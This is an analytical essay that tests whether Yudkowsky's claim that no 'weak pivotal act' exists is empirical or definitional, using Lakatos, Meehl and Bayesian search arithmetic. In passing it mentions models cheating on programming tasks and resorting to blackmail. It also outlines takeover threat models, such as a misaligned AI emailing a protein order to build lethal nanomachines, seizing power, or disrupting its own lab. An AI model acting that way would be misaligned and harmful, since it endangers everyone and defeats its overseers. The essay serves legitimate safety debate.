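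The same disagreement came up again under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, which complains that people use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter proposed a compromise in which a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a second plan for using it. If that plan would succeed provided humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then six years is enough. Without such a plan, the act must let people delay for as long as they need. The commenter said the acts they had seen from Yudkowsky were open-ended in this way, and preferred them because predictions that people will do something very new within a set number of years often fail. The poster reported that people who proposed delays usually hadn't thought about the second plan and were surprised to hear they needed one.

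A third participant did have a second plan, which was to delay AGI by ten years and spend the time solving alignment. They expected alignment to become much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but still to take longer than OpenAI's lead over its competitors, which they thought was about six months.

It is reasonable to ask what a delay is for, but the requirement makes every proposed counterexample harder to establish. The proposer must also show that people would solve alignment in ten years, which nobody can show beforehand. A defender who thinks alignment is extremely difficult could reject any temporary delay on this ground alone. The argument would then shift from what weak systems can do to how difficult alignment is. An open-ended delay avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a forecast of how long alignment will take.

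### Clarifying and evading

Definitions often change for good reasons, so the changes alone don't prove bad faith. The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined the difference in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64), a dialogue in which a teacher and his pupils discuss a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. The conjecture is that for every polyhedron

V − E + F = 2

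where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pupil called Alpha proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Delta, who considers the conjecture proved, answers that this object is a "monster" and no polyhedron at all, because a polyhedron is a surface and the hollow cube has two. Alpha then joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, which makes a single surface and gives 3. Delta says that by a polyhedron he of course meant something in which exactly two faces meet at every edge. Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the equation, which would "settle the dispute for ever".

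Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring. Alpha's mock definition would make the conjecture true by stipulation, and calling every world-saving system unsafe would do the same for the impossibility claim. Delta never goes that far, since each of his definitions leaves room for another counterexample, but he keeps adding clauses as they arise.

The teacher changes his position too. When a pupil refutes a step in his proof, he could save face by claiming he had meant something else, but he says that would be dishonest and admits he is replacing the step. To settle the quarrel over polyhedra, he suggests that the class list the competing definitions, leave out the one that guarantees the result, and look for a counterexample that counts as a polyhedron under even the strictest of the others. Alpha finds one, a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the sum is 0, and Delta responds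 with another definition.

Lakatos thought people could do better than giving up the conjecture or expelling the counterexample. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes his rules for doing so. Under these rules, an improved conjecture replaces the old one, using a new concept that comes from studying the proof, and the old counterexamples become examples in a new field of inquiry. A fair test for "pivotal" follows from Lakatos's dialogue. A new clause in the definition looks like evasion when somebody adds it after seeing an example, has no other use for it, and claims to have meant it all along.

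The change of November 2021 passes this test easily. The editor announced and dated it, gave a reason unrelated to any proposal, and kept the old wording on view. The demand for an open-ended delay has a basis in the 2015 definition, although people stated it in reply to proposals for temporary delays. Under that definition an act must matter a billion years later, and a delay that leaves everyone in the same position does not. Yudkowsky had also already treated a mere delay as no solution in item 4.

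Evasion would be easiest over the phrase "a year later" in item 7. Suppose somebody showed that a harmless system could delay every AGI project by eighteen months. Yudkowsky would presumably reject this and say that he had meant the year as a deadline for acting. Given item 4, he would probably be telling the truth, but he would sound exactly like Delta. He could prevent this by clarifying the wording before anyone makes such a proposal. Until he does, a challenger would do well to follow the teacher's advice and look for an act that passes every test in use, which means one that takes effect before the next builder is ready and lasts as long as people need. This standard is high, but the definition doesn't make it unreachable, because the GPU-melting nanomachines would meet it.

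One exchange shows how Yudkowsky responds to a proposal. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch, who prefers that many institutions share the work, imagined an "AI immune system" for the internet. Computers would become far more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Critch admitted that the idea needed much more detail and asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would be pivotal.

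Yudkowsky responded to Critch's proposal by asking what "way more secure" meant, who would run the devices and monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said nobody could tell whether the proposal was less frightening than burning all GPUs until Critch made it less vague. He didn't say it fell outside the definition. According to a LessWrong writer who later collected uses of the term, Yudkowsky also dismissed a plan based on electromagnetic pulses as infeasible but said he would change how he talks about pivotal acts if it worked.

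This is a better record than Delta's, but the comparison with geometry is limited, because no check as simple as counting the edges of a picture frame can show whether a plan to police every computer on Earth would succeed. A defender of the impossibility claim therefore has little need to bar monsters by changing the definition, since they can reject a proposal by doubting that it would work. Such doubts are about the world and may be well founded, but a critic often can't prove them wrong.

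Lakatos later accepted some stubbornness of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he argued that scientists may choose to protect the central theses of a research programme and revise the surrounding assumptions when predictions fail. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one. But he required the central theses and the assumptions together to produce predictions that could fail. By this standard, Yudkowsky may defend the impossibility claim against one proposal after another if he can say what we should expect to see if it is true.

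### The wider complaint about forecasts of doom

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, say that Yudkowsky's theories fail to meet this kind of requirement. They published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in November 2025 in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that current training methods give AIs preferences very unlike human ones, and that once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

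Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing AIs, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory that only makes predictions about future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour in today's chatbots is weak evidence about the chatbots' motives, because their makers trained them to act that way. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu compare this reply to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. They say such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

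The three critics find the behavior in the book's supporting cases, such as models cheating at programming tasks or resorting to blackmail, all too human, and so they count it as evidence against alien motives. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models and have since described each new finding as compatible with their theory.

Some readers rejected the demand for experimental evidence. One commenter argued that if someone can work out how a future model could deceive its trainers, there is reason to worry even though current models can't do it. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* grants that the arguments for doom are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, but denies that this makes them wrong. How likely someone finds doom then depends largely on their prior beliefs and how far they trust theory.

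In a separate discussion of falsifiability, a commenter distinguished claims that nobody could test even in principle, which are in some sense empty, from claims that people could test in principle but can't test yet, which are only hard to check. The commenter thought that great confidence in a claim of the second kind should arouse suspicion.

Barnett had made a similar complaint about MIRI earlier, and it led to an argument over whether one of two opposing views can be falsifiable when the other isn't. One of MIRI's defenders said that if two people expect the same events right up to the end, neither can use those events to refute the other, so it is unfair to call only one view unfalsifiable. An opponent answered that if Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the prediction that he will never return, but his absence tomorrow would not refute the prediction that he will return someday.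 MIRI's defender replied that each day of absence is still slight evidence against a return.

The opponent was defending Barnett's use of the word, but the example helps Yudkowsky's case on weak pivotal acts. Like "Jesus will not return", "There are no weak pivotal acts" would be refuted by one confirmed case. The belief that some undiscovered weak pivotal act exists is much harder to refute, because after every failed search there are more places to look. People would also be alive to see the impossibility claim refuted, whereas nobody would survive to see a forecast of human extinction come true. But the claim is harder to refute in practice than this suggests, because people would have to establish that the system that helped them would have been harmless even with bad goals, and they couldn't learn that just by watching it behave well.

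Most of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* doesn't bear on weak pivotal acts. Yudkowsky's claim concerns what a system could do *if* its goals were wrong, so it doesn't matter whether present training produces alien goals, human ones or good ones. If Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are right that developers can make AIs safe by fixing problems as they appear, people could trust strong systems and would have less need of a weak one. The impossibility claim would then be less important, but it would not be refuted.

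Their argument about gradual progress is more relevant. They deny that AI must jump from being too weak to resist control to being able to kill everyone, and they point to Microsoft as something in between, hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world. If AIs pass through this middle range, a weak pivotal act might be possible there. But the comparison doesn't show that such an act is possible, since Microsoft can't stop everybody else from building AGI.

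Yudkowsky's claim should also imply predictions that can be checked earlier. In the argument over Barnett's earlier complaint, one commenter said that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear on the way. If the power to stop every other builder always comes with the power to kill everyone, something similar should hold in smaller contests. Harmless systems should rarely help people defeat determined opponents who are as able as they are, and repeated cases where they did would count against Yudkowsky. Item 7 contains only one prediction about a particular weak system, that GPT-4 arguing on Twitter would not stop a competitor from building AGI. Almost anyone who disagreed with him would have predicted the same, so its success is very little evidence of who is right.

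Another critic of MIRI, in the same argument, pointed out that evidence can't reasonably make people more confident in a theory unless different evidence would have made them less confident. Yudkowsky explains the failure to find a weak pivotal act by saying that none exists. If he counts that failure in his favour, he should also become less confident when somebody comes close to finding one. His flat statement in item 7 that "nothing like that exists" leaves little room for this. This complaint fits the impossibility claim better than any other in the dispute, and he can answer it only with evidence about what weak systems can do.

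## The case that the claim is about the world

Evidence about weak systems can count for or against the impossibility claim only if the claim could be false. The simplest way to show that it could be is to describe, without contradiction, a world in which somebody performs a weak pivotal act. If the definitions alone ruled such acts out, any such description would be contradictory.

The definitions don't rule out a weak pivotal act, because passive safety depends on what a system would do if it had the wrong goals, while whether an act is pivotal depends on what other people's AI projects need to succeed.

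### A world with one rare mineral

Suppose that AGI can run only on chips containing a certain mineral. Laboratories learned this from a few grams found in a meteorite. On Earth the mineral lies in forty deposits deep underground, all still undiscovered. Several companies are prospecting, and one will probably find a deposit within two years. Then a university trains a narrow model on records of gravity, magnetism and rock samples. The model outputs the coordinates of all forty deposits and the amount of concrete needed to seal each one permanently. Governments that fear AGI buy the land and pour the concrete before any prospector arrives. Without the model, geologists would have needed a century of drilling to find all the deposits.

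This meets every condition in item 7. The sealed deposits stop all other AGI projects, the model made the sealing possible, and people could not have done it in time without the model. The model is also passively safe. If faulty training had led it to pick worthless sites, the drillers would have found nothing and the world would have been no worse off.

A model with bad goals could leave one deposit off the list, and a rival would then find it, build AGI and kill everyone. This omission would not make the model unsafe in Yudkowsky's sense. The rival would have found the deposit anyway, so the model would have failed to prevent a catastrophe without causing one. Yudkowsky calls a sponge "very passively safe" even though a sponge prevents nothing.

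Suppose instead that AGI runs on a pocket calculator, from a one-page program. To stop it, somebody would have to watch every calculator owner for as long as calculators exist. The impossibility claim is almost certainly true in that world. An AI there might be able to design a plague but not to help stop other AI, so a dangerous system would not necessarily make a pivotal act possible. The claim means the same thing in both worlds but is false in one and very probably true in the other, so its meaning alone cannot settle whether it is true.

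Yudkowsky's wording fits the view that the claim is about the world. In item 7, he says that only great power could change "the current world" so much that nobody else builds an AGI. He would have had no reason to write "current" if he thought the claim held in every world.

The mineral world doesn't make a weak pivotal act any more likely in the actual world. Here, chips are everywhere, as Yudkowsky says in item 4, and nobody knows of an ingredient that a few governments could lock away.

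### Four scores instead of one

Another imaginary case shows more clearly what the claim denies. Give every AI system a score from 0 to 10 on persuasion, hacking, engineering and mathematics. Call a system dangerous if it scores 6 or more on persuasion, hacking or engineering, and suppose that skill in mathematics hurts nobody by itself. A system with scores (*p*, *h*, *e*, *m*) is then passively safe when

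max(*p*, *h*, *e*) < 6

Suppose people without AI score (5, 5, 5, 6), and imagine two acts, either of which would stop every other AGI project. In "the lock", a mathematical discovery lets manufacturers make chips that cannot run AGI, and everybody adopts them. The lock requires scores of (2, 3, 5, 9). In "the raid", somebody breaks into every data centre and sends machines to wreck the chips. The raid requires scores of (3, 7, 8, 6).

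The lock is a weak pivotal act. People can't perform it because they score only 6 in mathematics, but a system that scores (2, 3, 5, 9) can make it possible and is safe because none of its dangerous skills is above 5. Even a system that scores (0, 0, 0, 9) is enough if people supply the persuasion, hacking and engineering themselves. The raid is not a weak pivotal act, because the system would have to supply a 7 in hacking and an 8 in engineering, and either score makes it dangerous. Claiming that no weak pivotal act exists amounts to claiming that every real pivotal act people can't perform requires a dangerous system, as the raid does.

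Someone who thinks of "power" as a single quantity will miss the difference:

| | Persuasion | Hacking | Engineering | Mathematics | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.25 | 6 |
| The lock | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4.75 | 9 |
| The raid | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

If power is the average score, the lock takes less power than people already have, so they should be able to do it without AI. If power is the highest score, the lock takes more power than the raid, so a system that could manage it must be even more dangerous. In both cases, the choice of scale alone rules out the lock, either because it doesn't need AI or because it is unsafe. Someone reasoning this way could honestly conclude that no act both needs AI and is safe.

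Yudkowsky encourages the mistake when he multiplies intelligence by capability to get a single level of danger. But in item 3 of the list that MIRI hosts, he describes dangerous systems by their particular abilities and opportunities. His examples include a system that can design nanomachines and has permission to build them, and one that can design them, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to put the ingredients together. He also includes a system that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that can treat people as machinery to manipulate and has any two-way contact with them. Somebody who had never heard of pivotal acts could apply this list, and the claim has content only if danger is defined in a way that allows this.

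On these scores, people have a 5 in persuasion, hacking and engineering, and a system is dangerous from 6 up, so any act that people can't do for lack of one of these skills takes a dangerous system. The claim therefore amounts to saying that there is no pivotal act for which people lack *only* the mathematics. Yudkowsky has said almost exactly this. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, reports in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that Yudkowsky claims, in an unfinished draft about the boxed theorem-prover, that powerful theorem-proving would not help save the world. That may be true, but it is a claim about what theorems can do.

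The result also depends on where danger begins. If a system became dangerous only at 8, an act that required (3, 7, 7, 6) would be a weak pivotal act, even though it takes more skill at hacking and engineering than people have. A defender of the claim therefore has to argue that danger begins soon after a system passes people in the skills that matter.

### What the claim rests on

Yudkowsky and his sympathizers give four main reasons for thinking that real pivotal acts are like the raid. Each could be false.

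**Stopping unwilling rivals takes great power.** Yudkowsky's point about equally able opponents matters more when there are many of them, because every one has to fail. A small advantage can be enough to beat one equal, but it is much less likely to be enough to beat them all. Someone with a 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals would have only about a 35% chance of beating all ten, if the contests were independent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

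How much power it takes to stop AGI depends on how easy AGI is to build. One of Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out in 2022 that, if it were easy enough, stopping AGI would mean stopping anyone with a gaming graphics card from building it in a home office. That is close to the world of the pocket calculator. If AGI could run only in a few enormous data centres, our situation would be closer to the mineral world.

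Another defender argued that even a treaty would be hard to get because the benefits of AI are large, there are many competitors, cheating is hard to detect, nobody knows exactly which research is dangerous, and time may be short. They added that general agreement on banning CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, took thirteen years. These are good reasons, but none of them is part of the meaning of "pivotal". An easy way to detect cheating would weaken the argument without changing any definition.

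**Abilities generalize.** Yudkowsky's example is that a system able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. The driving methods that training finds most easily don't depend on the car's colour, so somebody who wanted a system that failed with blue cars would have to add the failure deliberately.

If abilities in general carry over in this way, the four scores can't vary independently. Training might never produce a system with scores of (2, 3, 5, 9), because whatever raised its mathematics to 9 would also have raised its engineering to at least 6. The claim could then be true even if the lock were a real possibility and no act were like the raid, because every system able to help with the lock would also have dangerous skills that the lock doesn't need.

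But the example of the cars is too easy, because a car's colour has nothing to do with driving it. Finding minerals and deceiving people have little in common, and a system that can drive every car still can't fly an aeroplane. Yudkowsky's argument for the impossibility claim requires the methods for *pivotal* problems to carry over to mass murder, which is a much stronger claim than that methods generally carry over to something.

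Bensinger tries to fill this gap by arguing that advanced science takes relentlessly well-aimed thought, since a mind that follows every side issue will never finish. If a system has to be strategic about its own thinking, he argues, it is much harder to keep it from being strategic about the outside world. He quotes Yudkowsky asking about a machine able to invent nanotechnology, "why is it not also noticing that the world contains humans?" This argument is better than the one about cars because it gives a mechanism, but it applies only to acts that depend on new science of that difficulty. Bensinger says that promising pivotal acts seem to require such science, and he is right to hedge, since nobody has surveyed them all.

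Bensinger also thinks that a safe AGI is more likely to be safe because it doesn't represent human beings at all than because it values their survival. He adds that this would have to be combined with other safety measures, so he isn't describing a system that is safe because it is weak. But he evidently thinks a scientifically powerful machine that doesn't represent people is possible.

**Anything much smarter than people is a threat.** In Yudkowsky's example in item 2, a mind that can send email orders proteins from a company that makes them from DNA sequences, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix them in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory for machines that spread through the air, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once.

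Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that a pivotal act requires such a mind. In a comment below his argument, Bensinger says he doesn't think reaching nanotechnology requires "qualitatively superhuman" thinking. He says people could get there by themselves, but will probably destroy themselves with AGI first. He and another MIRI researcher once guessed at the difficulty, measuring it in years of hard work by ten copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. A simulation of that group running at a thousand times normal speed would finish a 500-year task in six months.

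On Bensinger's view, then, time is what's short, and a system could provide more of it by being fast without being cleverer than the best people. A human-level mind that ran a thousand times faster than its opponents would probably be dangerous anyway, because it could do about three years of planning every day. But then the danger comes from its speed, and a defender of the claim has to show that a system can't be this fast without also being able to plot. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed an act of this kind, in which an AGI builds fast simulations of human brains and people then run thousands of copies of their best thinkers. The AGI would need great skill in engineering but might need none in persuasion or hacking. Whether it would be safe depends on whether that much engineering skill is lethal by itself.

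One of Bensinger's readers argued that an AGI becomes dangerous only at a higher level of capability, because it has reason to kill everyone only if it is confident that it can replace all the human work that keeps it running. That takes far more than skill in science. If so, some systems may be able to save the world but have no reason to end it. The objection is only partly convincing. A system with wrong goals could kill a great many people by miscalculating, or could wait until it had made itself independent of humans. Passive safety also rules out every catastrophe, including those that would be against the AI's own interests.

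**A system that can disrupt other laboratories can disrupt its own.** The other laboratories have put vast resources into defending themselves, so an AI that gets past their defences can probably get past its owner's too. Its owner may even be the easiest target, since the AI is already inside. But the owner, unlike its rivals, can inspect the system, withhold information from it and switch it off. The argument also applies only to systems that do the disrupting themselves. The model in the mineral world puts every other laboratory out of business but could do nothing to the university that runs it.

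These reasons make it plausible that weak pivotal acts are rare. They don't establish that there are none, because each describes a tendency and a single exception would refute the claim. Suppose there were a hundred possible acts that would stop other AI, and each had an independent 1% chance of needing only a safe system. The chance that none was a weak pivotal act would be about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With ten such acts it would be about 90%. Nobody knows how many possible acts there are, and real ones would tend to succeed or fail together, so these figures only illustrate why it is harder to show that there are no weak pivotal acts than to show that they are rare.

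### Bensinger's version

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard statement of the case for AGI ruin, with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger wrote one, warning that people who hold the view really reached it by weighing many kinds of evidence. His argument is about AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at a human level. It has the following outline:

1. Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment, such an AI will want to kill everyone if it can, provided that it understands its situation and doesn't value human survival.
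2. Without breakthroughs, it won't value human survival.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or in worldwide coordination, people will soon make such AI capable enough to kill everyone.
4. If such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, it is very likely that early AI of this kind will kill everyone.
5. They are very unlikely to come in time.

The impossibility claim appears under the second premise rather than as a separate item on this list. Bensinger is considering whether people could at least get an early AGI to carry out one task that protects the world from other AGIs. A weak pivotal act would make that much easier, since nobody would have to give the AI good goals first. Bensinger answers that nobody has come up with an example, so it "seems very likely that there are no such acts".

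This inference makes sense only if the claim is about the world. If the claim were true by definition, like the claim that there are no married bachelors, a long and fruitless search would not be the reason to think it probably true. Bensinger also says "very likely" where Yudkowsky says that nothing like that exists, and the weaker wording suits the evidence better. How likely the claim is to be true depends on how hard people looked and how easily they would have recognized a weak pivotal act if they had found one.

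In a footnote, Bensinger says he thinks the easiest pivotal acts are "somewhat harder" than the easiest ways for an AGI with bad goals to seize power, though he expects AGI to become capable of both at around the same time. If he is right and AI improves along a single path, it will be able to seize power shortly before it can perform a pivotal act, and a weak pivotal act will never be possible. If the order were reversed, there would be a period, perhaps a short one, in which an AI could save the world but not yet take it over.

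Bensinger gives no argument for this order in the footnote, but there are reasons for it. Somebody seizing power can strike wherever the defences are weakest, while somebody protecting the world has to stop every builder and leave everyone alive. On the other hand, a pivotal act can have the help of governments, companies and the public, while an AI trying to seize power has to hide from them. Which of these matters more is a question of engineering and political science, not of definition.

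Another reader asked Bensinger why people, who already do science at a human level, can't perform pivotal acts if AI at that level can. Bensinger replied that the weakest such AI couldn't either. He had in mind the far more powerful systems he expects to follow within a few years. His answer supports the impossibility claim, since it implies that a pivotal act would take much more than the least capable AGI. But it also shows how much of the claim depends on a forecast about which abilities will arrive when.

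### People who accept the claim and still treat it as a question

Andrew Critch accepts the claim, though he has no interest in protecting Yudkowsky's conclusions. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he introduces the main part of item 7 with "I believe correctly" and calls it an important realization. He then uses it against the sort of plan that Yudkowsky seems to draw from it, reasoning that if no safe system can change the course of the world, nobody should encourage a single laboratory to try.

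Critch says that a lab intending to burn everyone else's chips would frighten its competitors into racing to build AGI first. The lab would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might steal the AGI on a thumb drive.

Critch agrees with the claim and treats it as a reason for laboratories to change what they do. A statement about the meaning of "weak" could not be such a reason. He accepts the claim because it is dangerous for one actor to force so large a change alone, which is a fact about the world. His agreement by itself doesn't prove that the claim has content, since two people who disagree about strategy can agree on a truism.

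The Arbital entry on pivotal acts also asks which pivotal act would make an AI that does it, and not certain other things, "a whole lot safer to build". It notes that anyone can make an AI that is perfectly safe but useless for this purpose, such as Google Maps or a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. It calls finding a useful one "not a trivial question", because "it turns out" that most interesting tasks take general mental abilities. People don't write "it turns out" about something they have stipulated. Like Arbital's open problem about limited AI, the entry asks only for a much safer system, but it shows that Yudkowsky's circle regarded the relation between safety and usefulness as something to discover.

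Yudkowsky came nearer to a concrete case in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (*TIME*, 2023). He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions even for armies, and wanted governments to enforce it by airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary. Yet he wrote that if he had complete freedom to write the laws, he might exempt AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train these systems on text from the internet, or "to the level where they start talking or planning". He would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the ban at all.

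The day after the article appeared, Yudkowsky said he had made the exception so that people could be made more intelligent. He thought smarter people had some chance of making things go well, but saw no realistic chance that very smart AI would.

This is very close to a weak pivotal act. Yudkowsky thinks a biology model of this sort might be safe enough to allow when almost nothing else is, and that it might help to produce people who could save the world. The older list on Arbital counted making people much more intelligent as a pivotal event. He can still consistently say that no weak pivotal act exists, because the ban would stop the other builders and the biology model would only help people use the time. The smarter people might also arrive too late, since he doubted that genetic engineering would be fast enough. But both replies are about timing and politics. If he believed that usefulness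 on this scale implied danger by definition, he could not have considered the exemption.

He also seems to have softened a little on setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter. In the same 2023 conversation, he suggested that people might train systems of about that level to be consistently smart, nice and charitable, and let a billion of them spread sanity there. He was listing desperate long shots and worried that nobody would find this one profitable, but if he considered it a long shot, he thought it had some chance of working.

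### Two earlier charges of circularity

Scientists have also been accused of making claims that are true by definition, and two of their replies are useful here. The better-known case is natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness, Darwin's explanation of how living things become so well suited to their surroundings depends on what "fitness" means. If the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that survive and reproduce, "the survival of the fittest" means only that the survivors survive.

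Susan Mills and John Beatty, two philosophers of biology, answered in 1979 that fitness is a propensity. A propensity is a tendency that a thing has because of what it is like, whether or not it ever shows. Sugar is soluble even while it is dry. On this view an organism's fitness depends on how many offspring it is likely to leave in its environment, which in the simplest case is the expected number

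*F* = Σ *p*ₙ · *n*

where *p*ₙ is the probability that it leaves *n* offspring. Take two identical plants in the same soil, each with an even chance of leaving ten seedlings or none. Both have a fitness of 5. If hail destroys one and the other leaves ten seedlings, the survivor was lucky and no fitter. Biologists can therefore judge fitness from roots, leaves and soil before they count any seedlings.

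The same treatment would make a system's danger a propensity, namely the harm it could be expected to do if its goals were wrong. People would estimate this from the system's skills, knowledge and access to the world, much as Yudkowsky does in item 3. They could not infer it from the fact that the system had made a pivotal act possible. Anyone who called the mineral-finder dangerous would have to describe how it could hurt someone.

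Defining danger as a propensity helps avoid circularity only if people estimate that propensity without already assuming that pivotal acts are dangerous. Philosophers found the same problem in discussions of Darwin's theory. "Organisms that are likely to leave more offspring will probably leave more" is still close to a truism, and the interesting part of the theory is its claims about which traits make the difference and why. Likewise, if people defined danger as a propensity to overpower those who resist, and then assumed that every pivotal act consists in overpowering those who resist, the claim that no weak pivotal act exists would again be true by definition.

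The other case is Edward Thorndike's law of effect in psychology, which holds, roughly, that animals repeat actions that have satisfying results. His critics asked how anyone could tell that a result was satisfying except by seeing the animal repeat the action. One of them, Leo Postman, noted that a critic could reword the definition as "The animal does what it does because it does it", though he thought this was not entirely fair.

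Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, replied by imagining a clever Martian who has never felt hunger or pleasure. The Martian watches a rat in a T-shaped maze and sees it gradually learn to always turn right. Turning right brings the rat nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also twists the rat's body to the right, puts it in a box with knots in the wood, and leads it to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these things one at a time and discovers that only the seeds make much difference.

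So far the Martian has learned only that seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. It then tries the seeds on rats that are learning to press levers, pull chains and roll marbles, and the seeds work there too. Meehl calls a thing that strengthens an action a reinforcer, and he calls it the "Weak Law of Effect" that whatever reinforces one action will reinforce any other the animal can learn. This could be false. Somebody would disprove it by finding a reward that strengthened one action but not another, after showing separately that the animal could learn the second action.

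Meehl admits that nobody can tell what is reinforcing without doing an experiment. He thinks this is as it should be, because no science can learn the facts from its definitions alone. He also lets defenders of the law explain away an awkward result, as long as somebody can check their explanation independently. If a rat learns without food or water, they may suggest that it had learned to associate something in the maze with food, but they have to be able to show when that happened.

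To apply Meehl's method to weak pivotal acts, researchers would identify a power in one setting and test for danger in another. They could look for systems that let one team beat an equally skilled opponent that resists, for example in attacking and defending computer networks. Other researchers, who didn't know the results, would give the same systems harmful goals in a sealed environment with different tasks and measure how much damage the systems could do. If Yudkowsky's reasons are sound, the systems that reliably decided the contests should nearly always be dangerous in the other tests too. A system that decided the contests but proved harmless everywhere else would count against him, unless someone could show independently that the tests had missed something.

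Such experiments could not settle the impossibility claim. Winning a contest between two teams is far easier than stopping every AI project on Earth, and Yudkowsky warns in item 12 of MIRI's version that problems that appear at high levels of intelligence may not show up at lower ones. Nobody can repeat a pivotal act the way Meehl's Martian could test sunflower seeds on as many rats as it liked, so the evidence would have to come from smaller cases and from arguments about how far those cases generalize.

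## The case that the claim is unsupported or badly posed

A critic can accept that the impossibility claim is about the world and still think Yudkowsky is far too sure of it. Other critics care little whether the claim is true. They think the danger from AI can end without a pivotal act, so they mainly dispute item 6, where Yudkowsky says that somebody must perform one.

### What a failed search can show

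Yudkowsky writes in item 11 of *AGI Ruin* that nobody knows of a weak pivotal act, though people have looked. How much this should persuade anyone depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Let *p* be the probability that someone gave to the existence of a weak pivotal act before the search, and let *d* be the chance that the search would have found one if it existed. After the search fails, the probability is

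*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The numerator is the chance that an act exists and the searchers miss it. The denominator is the chance that they find nothing, either because no act exists or because they miss it.

Suppose *p* is 30% and the search had a 50% chance of finding an act if one exists. It would then fail 85% of the time: 70% because no act exists and 15% because people missed it. Given that the search failed, the probability that an act exists is 15/85, or about 18%. If the search had only a 10% chance of finding an existing act, the probability is 27/97, or about 28%, only slightly below the original 30%.

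| Probability before the search | After failure, if *d* was 10% | After failure, if *d* was 50% | After failure, if *d* was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 70% | 68% | 54% | 19% |

To lower the probability that a weak pivotal act exists from 30% to 1%, a failed search would need to have had about a 98% chance of finding one if it existed. Somebody who says flatly that "nothing like that exists" because a search failed has to believe either that the search was about that reliable or that a weak pivotal act was very unlikely to begin with.

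The failure to find a weak pivotal act is some evidence that such acts aren't common, but much weaker evidence that none exist. If searchers have a 10% chance of finding any particular act, and the chances are independent, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one when there are ten, but only a 10% chance when there is one.

The search can also fail after someone has the right idea, because other people have to recognize it. If there is a 40% chance that someone thinks of the act and a 50% chance that readers then see that it would work, *d* is 20%.

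### How hard people have looked

Yudkowsky doesn't say in the list who looked for a weak pivotal act, for how long, or which proposals they rejected. He and his colleagues may have spent years on it in private, but there is little public evidence of a search. In January 2026, LessWrong's page for posts on the subject, *Pivotal Acts*, was a stub listing twelve items. Judging by their titles, two of them discuss something like a weak act. One, about AI systems for mathematics, had four comments, and the other, about bacteria that decompose metal, had nine. One of Yudkowsky's debates with Ngo had 152. The page is an incomplete index, since it leaves out the question about nanobots that eat "evil AGIs", but it doesn't suggest that many people had been looking for a weak act.

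A defender of Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that people who worried about AI had avoided the subject of pivotal acts for years. Most of them, the defender said, would have agreed that if several groups had AGI, one would destroy the world, but hardly any asked how the first group could stop the others. The defender thought that some people treated alignment as an amusing puzzle, and that those who took it seriously found pivotal acts too strange and frightening to think about.

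A reader replied that they had avoided the subject because talking about pivotal acts might give bad people ideas, and because others who were better at mathematics were presumably considering it in private. If many people reasoned this way, they were all leaving the search to one another. Another reader said that many alignment researchers had ignored pivotal acts because they expected AI to develop gradually and saw no need for one.

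Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar point about another failed search in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list. MIRI had tried to find a "coherent formula for corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off). Christiano didn't think MIRI's failure was much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. Society had put very little effort into alignment, and he thought MIRI probably couldn't solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. If he is right, MIRI's failure to find a weak pivotal act is also not much evidence that none exists.

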